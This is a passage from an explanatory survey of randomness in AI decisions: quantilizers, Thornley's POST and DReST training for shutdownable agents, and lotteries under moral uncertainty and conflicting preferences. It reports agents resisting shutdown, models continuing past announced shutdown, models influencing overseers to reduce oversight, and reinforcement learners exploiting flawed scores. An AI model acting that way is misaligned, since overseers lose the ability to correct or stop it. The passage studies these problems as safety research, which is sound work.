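Carey compared quantilizers with imitation and with ordinary reinforcement learning in three simulated tasks. In each task, the learner received a score that differed from the true goal.

| Task | Flawed score | True goal | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Reach the finish quickly | 901 |
| Hopper | Forward lean | Stay up and move forward | 3,835 |
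| Video Pinball | Points in the game | Points, minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 |

Reinforcement learning exploited the flawed score in all three tasks and did badly on the true goal. The hopping robot, for example, leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers did better than reinforcement learning in every task, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

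These results give little evidence that the benefit came from random draws. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks that learned to copy the best-scoring human demonstrations. In Hopper, the program averaged the network's predicted movements instead of drawing one at random, so the benefit there seems to have come from copying good demonstrations.

Carey also proved that the guarantee depends on the score overlooking only harms, not benefits, because the formula for expected harm requires h(a) ≥ 0. Suppose half of human actions have an overlooked benefit of 100 and the other half an overlooked harm of 100. The average is zero, so the base distribution looks safe. But if the harmful half scores higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 always does 100 units of harm, which exceeds any multiple of zero. When overlooked effects can be good or bad without limit, only imitating the whole base distribution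 has a guarantee.

### An agent with no preference about when it stops

An agent can achieve more of almost any goal by continuing to run, which gives it a reason to resist shutdown. Making the agent exactly indifferent to shutdown is a fragile solution, because if it is indifferent between running for one day and running for two, any improvement in the second day gives it a reason to stay on.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes a lack of preference that such improvements do not change. A *trajectory* is one possible course of the agent's operation from start to shutdown, and its length is the number of time steps before shutdown. The agent should have *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST). It may prefer a trajectory in which it does more of its job to another of the same length, but it should have no preference between trajectories of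 different lengths, however much better one of them becomes.

Thornley defines preference by behavior. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. By this definition, an agent that satisfies POST has to choose among lengths at random when it can pick one directly, and it then does the best it can within the chosen length.

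Thornley argues that such an agent would not also choose at random whether to resist shutdown, because real choices rarely determine when an agent will stop and only change the probabilities. If it did choose at random, it would be useless for safety. Thornley's example is a misaligned agent that wants paperclips and can either allow shutdown or spend some of its resources resisting it.

| | Allow | Resist |
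|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if it runs for one step | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if it runs for two steps | 3 | 2 |
| Chance that it runs for two steps | 10% | 90% |
| Average number of paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes the average number of paperclips resists shutdown. An agent that satisfies POST allows shutdown every time, because resisting would leave it with one fewer paperclip whether the run is short or long. Resisting would only make the longer run more likely, and the agent does not prefer the longer run to the shorter one.

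This step also relies on the principle that an agent with no preference between some outcomes won't give up anything to make one of them more likely. Thornley compares this to a customer who will get a free ice cream in a flavor chosen by spinning a wheel. If she has no preference between the flavors, she won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. The resulting rule, which Thornley calls *Neutrality*, is that the agent never gives up anything to shift probability between lengths.

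### Training the random choice

Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to produce fixed choices. To get random ones, Thornley and co-authors designed a reward called *Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories* (DReST). The agent repeats the same task many times and cannot see or remember which trajectory lengths it chose before, so, like the absent-minded driver, it can vary its choices only by randomizing.

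In run number i, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where a is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. The term (i − 1)/k is how often it would have chosen that length if it had divided its runs evenly. The agent therefore earns less for a length it has chosen too often and more for one it has neglected. Dividing by m, the most it could collect at that length, removes the advantage of longer runs that offer more coins.

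Take λ = 0.9 and two lengths. After ten long runs in a row, another long run earns 0.9⁵ = 0.59 times the basic reward, and a short one earns 1.69 times. To see why an even split is best, consider just two runs in which the agent chooses the long one with probability p and always collects everything it can. Its expected total reward is about

1.949 + 0.211p(1 − p),

which is largest at p = 1/2. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, prove for the general case that any policy with the highest expected reward splits its choices evenly and does as well as possible at each length.

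DReST rewards a set of choices for having the right frequencies, as Jang and colleagues suggested for language models. DReST covers only even splits.

### What the experiments found

The experiments score agents on *neutrality* and *usefulness*. The neutrality score, which is distinct from Thornley's rule of the same name, is the entropy of the agent's choice of length. With two possible lengths, it is 1 for an even split, about 0.74 for a 79/21 split, and 0 if the agent always chooses the same length. The usefulness score is the share of available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

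Thornley and colleagues first trained simple agents to collect coins in a small grid, where pressing a button delayed shutdown. The agents learned to be useful and neutral, but each was tested in the same grid it had trained in. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested neural networks on 200 grids with layouts the networks had not seen. An updated account with the same title, on the forum LessWrong, adds two language models, which chose between written options in unfamiliar tasks.

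| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B, before DReST | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-8B, after DReST | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before DReST | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after DReST | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The grid agents trained with DReST were more useful on new grids than those trained with the ordinary reward, but less useful on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues think random choices kept the DReST agents from fitting the training grids too closely. Another possible reason is that DReST and the usefulness score both divide by m, while the ordinary reward doesn't.

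Whether the agents would allow shutdown is a separate question. In an early test with a smaller Llama model, Cullen and colleagues offered the agents a higher expected reward for influencing a human overseer in a way that reduced oversight. The model with ordinary training did so in 91% of cases and the DReST model in 47%. But a model that had merely learned to toss a coin whenever it saw this type of question would score about the same as the DReST model.

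The updated experiments are more informative. In 500 new prompts, a model could accept a lower score at each run length to make a longer run more likely, which raised its expected score, as in the paperclip example. DReST cut Qwen's average probability of making this trade from 62% to 30% and Llama's from 42% to 23%. If DReST had only made the models more random, these probabilities would have moved toward 50%.

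Neutrality implies a rate of zero, and both models are still far from that. However, paying was the most likely answer in only 0.6% of prompts for Qwen and in none for Llama, down from 59% and 53%, so at temperature zero they would almost never have paid.

Further tests checked whether the models had learned the intended rule. Qwen favored influencing shutdown when doing so improved its score at every length, was nearly indifferent when doing so carried no penalty, and tended to avoid it when it lowered the score. Llama avoided influencing shutdown even when doing so improved its score at every length, so it seems to have learned a cruder rule. That rule might be safer in some cases but would make the model less useful.

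### Is the price too high?

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that POST makes agents perform much worse. Suppose an agent can collect coins worth 2 in a short run or 4 in a long one. A DReST agent collects 3 on average, while an ordinary agent collects 4. If the long run were worth 1,000, the DReST agent would average 501. Its usefulness score would be a perfect 1 in both cases, because each run is scored only against others of the same length.

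Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. Thornley answers that a deployed agent will face choices between probabilities and won't toss a coin between short and long runs. With some extra assumptions, Thornley derives a rule called *Neutrality+*, under which the agent adds up an action's values at each possible run length and ignores how likely each length is. Such an agent can still invest for the future. If one action earns the user $1 immediately and another earns $3 a step later, their sums over two possible lengths are 1 + 1 = 2 and 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent waits for the $3.

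Ignoring the probabilities can still lead to bad choices. If the later payment were $1.50, the agent would take the $1 now, even with a 99% chance of running long enough to earn the larger amount. Thornley's method lets developers prevent this by training the agent to give more weight to longer running times. But the weights cannot depend on the agent's own actions, so the agent will not spend effort to keep itself running, even when its user would want it to. For example, someone else would have to renew its server contract.

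Thorstad also compares the agent to someone who reasons that he should not pay his taxes, because whether or not he goes to jail, he will have more money if he hasn't paid. He ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley had already replied to a similar example, in which a man demands $10 to protect your parked car. You should pay because you would rather lose $10 than have a smashed windshield. The agent has no such preference for a longer run, so its reasoning is consistent. That answers the objection that the agent is irrational, but users may well prefer longer runs, and they lose out when runs are shorter.

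Thorstad doubts that this sacrifice is necessary. In experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, three leading models kept working past an announced shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that explaining how to comply eliminated the behavior in the three models they tested. None of Schlatter's tasks involved serious harm, and Thorstad thinks a model that cares at all about people might well stop when told that it is about to cause a catastrophe. But Thornley intends POST as a backup for when other training has failed and the agent doesn't care enough about people. Thorstad's argument bears on how often developers would need that backup, which evidence from models that follow clear instructions can't settle.

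### When resisting costs nothing

Thornley's argument also requires that resisting shutdown make the agent worse off at some trajectory length and better off at none. This condition can fail by accident, as when an agent builds its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the best site. Thornley recommends having several ways to shut an agent down.

The case is harder if surviving an attempt to resist would show the agent that it is powerful. Suppose it then expects a two-step run to yield 10 paperclips if it resists and 3 if it allows shutdown. Resisting is now worse in a one-step run but better in a two-step run, so Neutrality does not rule it out. With equal weights, the sums are 4 for allowing shutdown and 10 for resisting, so Neutrality+ favors resisting. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, and that a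 feeble attempt would take fewer resources. In Thornley's example, such an attempt raises the chance of a longer run by only 0.01 percentage points.

An agent could also create other agents that resist shutdown. In the discussion below *Towards shutdownable agents*, a respondent concedes that POST does not guarantee that an agent won't do this, but points out that exact copies would share the agent's lack of preference and that the agent would not sacrifice anything to hide what it was doing. A commenter on Thornley's earlier post *The shutdown problem* doubts that developers could train such an absolute constraint into a model, and guesses that it would cripple a model that had it.

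### What the random choice shows

A quantilizer's random draw directly reduces risk because it keeps any one action from becoming too likely. An agent that satisfies POST is meant to allow shutdown every time, without a random draw. Its random choices between trajectory lengths are used to train and reveal a lack of preference between them, and they provide no protection if that lack of preference does not carry over to other decisions.

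A model could also split its answers evenly because it has learned that questions in a certain format call for each answer half the time. It would then get a perfect neutrality score even if it still preferred to stay on in other situations. Tests in which a model can give something up to delay shutdown are therefore better evidence than the score, and they would be stronger still if the model had to take real actions instead of choosing from a list.

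An agent can lack a preference and still make the same choice every time. A driver might do this at a stop sign where both options are equally good. Thornley notes that some theorists expect such an agent to stick with the status quo, but objects that it isn't always clear what the status quo is. Random choice is also useful in training, because developers can easily see which length an agent chose and reward it based on that. A fixed choice could reflect either a preference or a habit of breaking ties the same way.

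*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proposes a design for the shutdown problem that does not depend on random choice. The agent gives shutdown instructions absolute priority over its task, so no amount of success at the task can make up for disobeying one. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that an agent would find this hard to learn from examples of human preferences. The agent would also have to recognize what counts as evading shutdown. For example, it may persuade a user to keep it running by doing good work, but not by manipulation. Thornley proposed POST partly to avoid having to teach an agent that distinction.

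## Breaking ties and acting under moral uncertainty

An agent may have no preference between two options because it values them exactly equally, or because it cannot compare them, in which case philosophers call the options *incomparable*. A small bonus to one option breaks an exact tie, as it does for an agent that is indifferent to shutdown. But a $5 discount on one flight won't make the choice easier for Zollman's traveler, who cannot weigh his career against a morning with his family.

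### What a coin can settle

In an old puzzle, a donkey called Buridan's ass starves between two equally good piles of hay because it cannot decide which to eat. Flipping a coin would save the donkey, but so would a rule such as "go left". Icard mentions that some philosophers think such ties almost never happen, because further thought will always reveal a difference between the options.

*Random Decisions as Rational Decisions* (Shao, 2025) discusses an objection from the philosopher Chislenko. Before tossing a coin, you have to choose a coin and decide which side stands for which option. If you can make those choices without a coin, you could have chosen between the options the same way.

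Shao replies that people regret a bad result less when they chose by tossing a coin. Suppose you remember that one of two restaurants suits you, but not which. A meal is worth 10 at the right one and 5 at the wrong one, so either choice has an expected value of 7.5. A coin toss has the same expected value, but you will blame yourself less if you end up at the wrong restaurant. Tossing a coin can be better even when the options aren't tied. If you are 51% sure that the first restaurant is the right one, going there is worth 7.55 and tossing a coin 7.5, so tossing is better if it reduces expected regret by more than 0.05. This argument applies to a program only if the program is choosing for someone who would feel the regret.

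Tossing a coin between incomparable options ends the delay but doesn't identify the better option, and doing it repeatedly is risky. Suppose the traveler has a ticket for the early flight and a $5 voucher. Someone offers to exchange both for a ticket on the late flight, and then to exchange that for a ticket on the early flight without the voucher. He can't rank the options in either exchange. If he tosses a coin each time, he has a 25% chance of ending up with his original flight but no voucher. If the flights were exactly tied, he would refuse the first exchange, because the voucher would make the early flight the better option. To avoid the loss when they are incomparable, he has to remember what he has given up and never accept something worse.

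### Equal claims and unequal numbers

A coin toss can also be the fair way to treat people. The philosopher John Broome holds that a person has a *claim* to something when fairness is a reason to give it to them. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) explains his theory with two patients who need the same kidney and are alike in every way that matters. Giving it to one of them without a lottery overrides the other's claim. A fair lottery gives both a chance, which Broome considers the next best thing to getting the kidney.

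People disagree about what to do when one group is larger than the other. John Taurek argued in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977) that someone who can save either one stranger or five others could toss a coin, which gives all six people an even chance. Critics such as Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon answer that the claim of the one balances the claim of one of the five, so the other four must break the tie. Taurek denied that five deaths are worse than one from any neutral standpoint, so for him the extra people don't break the tie, just as the $5 doesn't break it for the traveler. A compromise is to pick one of the six at random and save all five if the person picked is among them. On average, the coin saves 3 people, this lottery saves about 4.3, and always choosing the larger group saves 5.

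Many people share some of Taurek's intuition. In *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021) had students earn money in a dull task. Some of them then had to decide whether one other participant or two would lose their earnings, or let a computer choose between these outcomes with even odds. When real money was at stake, 48% of 50 deciders took it from the one person and 46% chose the random draw. When the choice was hypothetical, only 35% chose the draw. The instructions said that deciders would find out whom they had hurt, so those who chose the draw weren't trying to avoid knowing. When 72 other students rated the morality of each choice, half gave their highest rating to the random draw. But losing about €9 is much less serious than losing one's life, and the groups differed by only one person.

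Broome also applies his argument to unequal claims. If equal claims call for equal chances, it would be odd for someone with a slightly weaker claim to have no chance. He therefore proposes a lottery in which each person's chance is proportional to the strength of their claim. The talk *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* extends this idea to choosing principles for AI systems when people's values conflict.

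Suppose the strength of a claim to a kidney is the patient's chance of surviving with it, and two patients have chances of 51% and 49%. A lottery weighted by these chances lowers the average chance that the kidney saves a life from 51% to about 50%. Brad Hooker objects that such lotteries are very unfair when claims differ greatly. If the chances were 99% and 1%, the second patient would sometimes win a kidney that would almost certainly be wasted. The lottery lowers the average chance of saving a life by the same amount in both cases, just under one percentage point, so Hooker's objection is about what happens to the first patient in the rare case where the second wins.

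Jain and colleagues respond with a *partial lottery*. The strongest claimants receive the good outright, the weakest receive nothing, and only those near the cutoff enter the draw.

### Many employers with one model

A lottery matters more when many organizations rely on the same scores. Suppose four employers each have 100 interviews to offer, and the same 400 equally good applicants apply to all of them. If all four use one model and interview its top 100, the same 100 people get four interviews each and the other 300 get none. If each employer holds its own lottery, the total number of interviews is the same, but each applicant has a 0.75⁴, or 32%, chance of getting none, so about 127 people go without. The draws have to be independent, so the employers must not share a random seed.

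Jain and colleagues call the share of people whom every decision-maker rejects the *systemic exclusion rate*. They report that over 60% of the 100 largest US companies use the same supplier of hiring software, though each company may adapt its model. Rejections can also build up over time, because a patient who misses one treatment may be less healthy, and so score worse, when the next one becomes available.

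Their other argument is that the scores are less certain than they look. In a standard dataset for predicting income, 95% of people have the same recorded features as at least one person with a high income and one with a low income. A small difference in score may therefore not show who has the stronger claim, and a lottery among people with similar scores may sacrifice little or nothing.

Jain and colleagues tested this with Swiss records from 2003, treating help with finding work as the scarce good. They aimed to give it to the quarter of people most likely to stay unemployed for at least a year. About 44% of everyone in the data stayed unemployed that long, compared with about 63% of those the models ranked in the top quarter. The researchers then gave half the places to the people with the highest scores and assigned the rest by weighted lottery among people near the cutoff. This lowered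 the success rate by only 0.8 percentage points.

They also trained 11 versions of each model on different random halves of the training data. People got a place if all 11 versions ranked them in the top quarter, and the others entered a lottery weighted by how many versions had ranked them that high. With one type of model, the lottery filled 32% of the places and performance fell by 0.2 points. It fell by 0.6 points with a lottery of the same size among people near the cutoff.

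In simulations with a similar selection rate and more than two deciders, giving up about 2% of the expected benefit reduced systemic exclusion by more than 20%. This reduction would be smaller if the deciders used different models whose mistakes were unrelated, because a person whom one decider misjudged would already have a fresh chance with the next.

Jain and colleagues limit their proposal to scarce goods that people compete for. They reject lotteries in criminal trials, because one defendant's guilt doesn't depend on the strength of the case against another. They also don't think inconsistent human judges provide the same benefit as a lottery, since human bias tends to concentrate bad outcomes on the same groups.

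### Whether chance can keep machines out of ethics

The physicist and philosopher Alexei Grinbaum wants machines to use chance for a different reason. In *Randomness*, an interview on the website of the telecom company Orange, he discusses a driverless car that cannot avoid hitting someone. He argues that no formula for choosing the victim will ever be ethically flawless, and that good and bad should remain human concepts. If the car chooses at random, it does not judge whose life matters more.

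But whoever programs the car to draw at random has already made a moral choice. With even odds between hitting one person and hitting five, the car hits three people on average, compared with one if it always minimizes the number. The programmer also has to decide how likely each outcome should be and which outcomes to include, such as swerving into a wall and injuring the passenger. Frédéric Serval, the data analyst who interviews Grinbaum, points out that people always define what an algorithm optimizes. An article in Vice argues that there is no value-free way to decide what a driverless car should do. Shao gives the example of the Batman villain Harvey Dent, whom we blame for killing someone even though he tossed a coin to decide.

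Grinbaum could accept all this and still say that the responsibility now lies with people, where he wants it, but people are also responsible for what a car with a fixed rule does, because they wrote the rule. A random draw would express the moral view that nobody should choose between these lives, and this view needs a defense like any other.

Grinbaum also thinks the draw only has to look random to users, which would make it easy for a manufacturer to secretly favor its own customers. Bodenschatz and colleagues say one advantage of automated draws is that outsiders can check them in the program's code, which bears on the duty to explain decisions to the people affected.

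### Kira's dinner

A programmer who wants a car or an assistant to behave ethically may be unsure which moral theory is right. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) compares ways to act under this uncertainty, using the example of Kira, who is choosing her dinner. She divides her *credence*, or degree of belief, among four views. Human Welfare counts only the welfare of people. Vertebrate Welfare also counts pigs but not clams, and Animal Welfare counts all animals. No Pork forbids eating pork and does not rank the other dishes.

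Newberry and Ord give no numbers for the stakes, so suppose the four views score the dishes as follows. Zero means a dish is permissible, and a negative score shows how bad it is.

| | Human Welfare (40%) | Vertebrate Welfare (30%) | Animal Welfare (10%) | No Pork (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | 0 | −50 | −50 | −100 |
| Linguine with clams | −1 | 0 | −30 | 0 |
| Lentil curry | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

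If Kira follows her *favorite theory*, the one with the most credence, she eats the pork pie, even though she is 60% sure that this is wrong. The result also depends on how she counts theories. Someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten versions, and 10% in egoism would have to follow egoism. If Kira instead picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she eats the linguine, which she gives a 50% chance of being permissible. But this method ignores how bad a mistake would be.

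*Maximizing expected choice-worthiness* treats moral doubt like any other doubt. For each dish, Kira multiplies each theory's score by her credence in that theory and adds up the results. The pie scores −40, the linguine −3.4 and the curry −1.1, so she eats the curry. This method needs a common scale for all four theories, and many philosophers doubt that one exists. If Animal Welfare scored the linguine at −6 instead of −30, she would eat the linguine. A theory with enormous stakes can also dominate the decision. For example, a view on which killing an insect is as bad as killing a person could determine much of what Kira does, even if she thinks it is almost certainly false.

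Under *random dictatorship*, Kira draws one theory with a probability equal to her credence in it and does what it recommends. She eats the pie with probability 40%. If she tosses a coin between the two dishes No Pork allows whenever she draws that theory, she eats the linguine with probability 40% and the curry with probability 20%. The method requires no common scale, and splitting a theory into several versions that give the same verdicts on the dishes doesn't change these probabilities. However, its average score on the table's scale is −17.6, far below the curry's.

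Newberry and Ord prefer *proportional chances voting*, in which imaginary delegates represent the theories in a parliament. Human Welfare has 40 delegates, Vertebrate Welfare 30, Animal Welfare 10 and No Pork 20. The delegates bargain and then vote, and each dish's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If they make no deals, the odds are the same as under random dictatorship. Newberry and Ord think the delegates would probably agree on the curry, because none of them strongly objects to it.

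With the scores above, Human Welfare would reject a deal on either the curry or the linguine if dinner were the only matter under discussion. Without a deal, it has a 40% chance of getting the pie and an average score of −0.8, which is better than certain curry at −2 or certain linguine at −1. But No Pork expects to lose 40 from the chance of pie, so it has good reason to offer its votes on a later question that Human Welfare cares about more. Newberry and Ord allow this kind of trade, and they also let delegates suggest new options, such as a better curry.

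### Why proportional chances encourage compromise

Suppose Kira has 60% credence in one theory and 40% in another, and each theory scores three options from 0 to 100.

| Option | First theory (60%) | Second theory (40%) | Expected choice-worthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| C | 65 | 45 | 57 |

If the majority decides, A wins and the first theory has no reason to bargain with the second. Under proportional chances, A wins 60% of the time and B 40%, so the expected value is 60 for the first theory and 40 for the second. Both do better by agreeing on C, which gives them 65 and 45. The minority's chance of winning therefore gives the majority a reason to bargain. Maximizing expected choice-worthiness picks A, even though A is as bad as possible according to the second theory. Newberry and Ord argue that this method tends to favor such extremes.

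Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, specify which deal the theories should reach. They use a rule from the mathematician John Nash, which multiplies each theory's gain over having no deal and picks the option with the largest product. For C, the product is (65 − 60) × (45 − 40) = 25. If the second theory multiplied all its scores by ten, every product would be ten times as large and the choice would stay the same, so a theory can't gain influence by using bigger numbers.

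### Lost compromises and the doomsday button

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained simple AI agents to act on several moral theories at once and considered letting a randomly drawn theory decide, a method called random dictatorship. The first of their two objections is that this method never picks an option that is every theory's second choice. In their example, each of two theories gives its own top option 100 points, the other's top option 0, and a compromise 99. With equal credences, random dictatorship averages 50 points under each theory instead of 99. Bargaining before the draw solves this, because the compromise scores higher under both theories than the draw does on average.

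Their second objection is harder to answer. Suppose an agent can press a "doomsday button" that, for example, shuts down the internet forever. Theories with 99.9% of the credence consider this terrible, but a theory that opposes all technology has the remaining 0.1% and wants it. If chances match credences, the agent presses the button with probability 0.1% each time it decides. The chance that it does so at least once in 1,000 independent decisions is

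1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A random draw among moral views protects minority views by selecting them some of the time, but some of those views recommend irreversible actions. Over 10,000 decisions, the draw will almost certainly select at least one such action.

Bargaining might prevent this, but the theory that favors pressing the button would trade away its small chance only for a large concession. In Ecoffet and Lehman's example, the theory with 60% of the credence gives the button −10,000 points and its own favorite action 100. It therefore loses about 10 points per decision from a 0.1% chance of the button. If the smaller theory instead favored a harmless action worth 0 points to the larger one, the loss would be only 0.1 points. The larger theory would thus concede up to a hundred times as much to remove the chance of doomsday as to remove the chance of the harmless action.

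Newberry and Ord argue that a theory in their parliament can't gain influence by assigning high stakes to a decision, because the credence in that theory determines its number of votes. But a theory can gain bargaining power by favoring outcomes that the other theories rank as very bad. Kira's parliament would then be like someone known to give in to threats.

### One draw for a whole policy

The agent could instead draw a theory once, before it starts, and follow it from then on. The total chance of doomsday is then 0.1%, however many decisions follow. Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that this would work in practice, because many teams will deploy agents and each agent will need its own draw. With 500 independent draws, the chance that at least one agent presses the button is 39%. Developers would also seem to need a new draw each time they change the credences.

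Storing the random number would solve the problem with updates. The agent could draw a number between 0 and 1 and follow the anti-technology theory only if the number is below 0.001. If the credence in that theory later changes, the developer can move the boundary and keep the number. The chance that the agent ever follows the theory is then the theory's highest credence at any time, instead of the sum over all the updates. Different teams could also share one public number. Their agents would then fail together, but the button does its damage the first time anyone presses it, so sharing the number lowers the risk. The teams would have to cooperate, though, and a 0.1% chance of losing the internet forever is still far too high.

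Whether a risk seems acceptable can depend on how many decisions one considers together. In *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (LSE, 2021), the philosopher Johanna Thoma gives the example of a rescue center that can either save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Someone considering a single rescue may reasonably prefer the certain one. Over 100 rescues, the gamble saves about 150 people instead of 100 and is almost sure to save more. In the case of the button, considering many decisions together is a reason for more caution, because a developer whose policy covers millions of decisions can't ignore a 0.1% risk that the user of one agent may ignore.

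### Ruling out catastrophic options

A more direct fix is to remove catastrophic options before the draw. The rule can't exclude every option that any theory counts as catastrophic, because the theory about insects could then rule out almost anything Kira does. A workable rule might exclude an irreversible option if it is disastrous under theories that together hold at least 90% of the credence. This rule would exclude the button. Whoever sets the threshold decides how much minority views count, and a theory with 5% credence would have no influence on which options are excluded when the stakes are highest. That seems acceptable when a mistake can't be undone.

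Excluding such options also helps methods that don't use chance. Ecoffet and Lehman tested *variance voting*, which rescales each theory's scores to have the same spread, weights them by credence, and picks the option with the highest total. They used a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it toward one. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while a rule-based theory counts only the people the agent harms.

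| | Divert the trolley | Do nothing | Press the doomsday button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −5 | −300 |
| Rule-based theory | −1 | 0 | −10 |

With five people on the track and 60% credence in utilitarianism, an agent with only the first two options diverts the trolley. If it can also press the button, it does nothing, even though the button is the worst option under both theories. The −300 stretches utilitarianism's scale so much that the gap between −1 and −5 is very small after rescaling. If the developer removes the button before the vote, the agent diverts the trolley again.

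### Bargaining without the final draw

Newberry and Ord propose a way to keep a lottery's incentive to compromise without the risk that it selects a disastrous option. Their imaginary delegates bargain and vote as though a lottery will follow, but the option with the most votes wins, so the doomsday button, with 0.1% of the votes, is never pressed. Real politicians would soon realize that no lottery takes place, but the designer can stipulate what imaginary delegates believe.

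This can go wrong when the votes are split. Suppose Kira's delegates reach no deal, Vertebrate Welfare votes for the linguine, and Animal Welfare and No Pork vote for the curry. The pie wins with 40 votes, against 30 each for the linguine and the curry, although the other 60 delegates think it far worse than either alternative. Delegates who expect a lottery have no reason to unite behind one dish, because a vote for either lowers the chance of pie by the same amount.

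Kaczmarek and colleagues consider a similar repair. In their version of the trolley problem, the only way to save two strangers is to push a man called George into the trolley's path. The decision maker has 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing him and 90% in one that forbids it. No compromise between the theories is possible, so a lottery would kill George one time in ten. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt object that the right act shouldn't depend on a random process. If the decision maker instead chooses the option with the better odds in the lottery, George is always safe. But the 10% theory then has no influence whenever no compromise is available, which removes the protection that proportional chances were supposed to provide.

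### Splitting resources instead of drawing

A decision-maker can divide money or time among moral theories instead of choosing one theory by lottery to direct all of it. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe Jane, who can't decide whether morality requires her to give her fortune to a deworming program abroad or to local soup kitchens. They think she should divide it between the two in proportion to her credence in each view. They note that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy does something similar with billions of dollars.

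If every dollar does the same amount of good, splitting the money evenly and drawing lots for the full sum at even odds have the same average value under each theory. Splitting is better if the first dollars do the most good. For example, if giving x to a cause is worth √x, an even split of 100 is worth 7.1 under each theory, while an even draw is worth 5 on average. A draw is better if a project needs the full sum to achieve anything.

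Splitting can also be wasteful. Jane might be torn between a theory that favors more births and one that opposes all births. If she gives half her money to a fertility program and half to a contraception program, the effects cancel out. Kaczmarek and colleagues assign 10 points to the program each theory favors, −10 to the one it opposes, and 3 to malaria nets. Both the split and an even draw between the two programs are then worth 0 under each theory, so spending everything on nets is better under both. Many choices, such as whether to push George, can't be split at all.

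### The cost of wavering

An agent that draws again for each decision may repeatedly undo its own work. A commenter on the forum post *Sortition Model of Moral Uncertainty*, which proposes picking a theory at random, compares this to a game with two envelopes, one of which contains $10. You think there is a 55% chance that the money is in the first envelope. You pay $1 to take an envelope and then get 100 chances to switch for another $1 each. If you keep the envelope you take, you earn $4.50 on average with the first and $3.50 with the second. If you draw again at every chance, in proportion to your credences, you switch about 50 times and lose about $45.

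Another commenter replies that when an agent changes its moral view, it also changes its mind about what is in the envelopes, so there is no fixed prize to lose. But the first commenter gives a moral version in which each switch involves a small wrong by the standards of both theories. After enough switches, the agent has done worse by both standards than if it had stuck to either theory. An AI agent that alternated daily between building a dam and removing it would be in this position.

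Separate draws can do harm even when no decision reverses another. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She gives equal credence to two moral theories. Under the first, reducing extinction risk matters a lot and killing the one is slightly better than letting two die. Under the second, not killing matters a lot and helping the homeless is slightly better than reducing extinction risk. Suppose that, under each theory, choosing the better option is worth 10 points on the question that matters more and 1 point on the other.

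| Method | Average for each theory |
|---|---|
| A separate fair draw for each question | 5.5 |
| One fair draw that settles both questions | 5.5 |
| A deal: let the two die and reduce extinction risk | 10 |

The separate draws have a 25% chance of making Jenny kill the one and help the homeless, which scores only 1 point under each theory. The single draw avoids that result, but only the deal achieves what matters most under each theory. Finding that deal requires bargaining over both questions together.

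Removing chance doesn't guarantee consistency either. Newberry and Ord describe three equally credible theories that rank three options in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. In pairwise votes, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. An agent that votes on each pair as it comes up can switch from A to C, then to B, then back to A.

Considering every future decision together would solve these problems, but no person can do that. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest bargaining over all the plans the agent can decide on now, which would include both of Jenny's questions. Developers who fix an AI system's policy before deployment can plan for many more situations than Jenny can. They could work out the compromises in advance, exclude the catastrophic options, and use a random draw only where the theories still disagree and a mistake would be reversible.

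## Lotteries when people's preferences conflict

Majority votes among people can form a cycle, as they did among the three moral theories with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. This matters for language models because developers train them partly on people's choices between pairs of answers. Suppose users ask what their town should do with a budget surplus. Answer A recommends lower taxes, B better roads and C a new library. A hundred people rank the answers as follows.

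| Ranking, best first | People |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 35 |
| B, C, A | 20 |
| C, A, B | 25 |
| C, B, A | 20 |

Suppose 100 people rank three answers a model could give. Sixty prefer A to B, 55 prefer B to C, and 65 prefer C to A, so A beats B by 20, B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 30. Each person's ranking is consistent, but if the model always gives the same answer, there is another answer that most people prefer.

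### The maximal lottery

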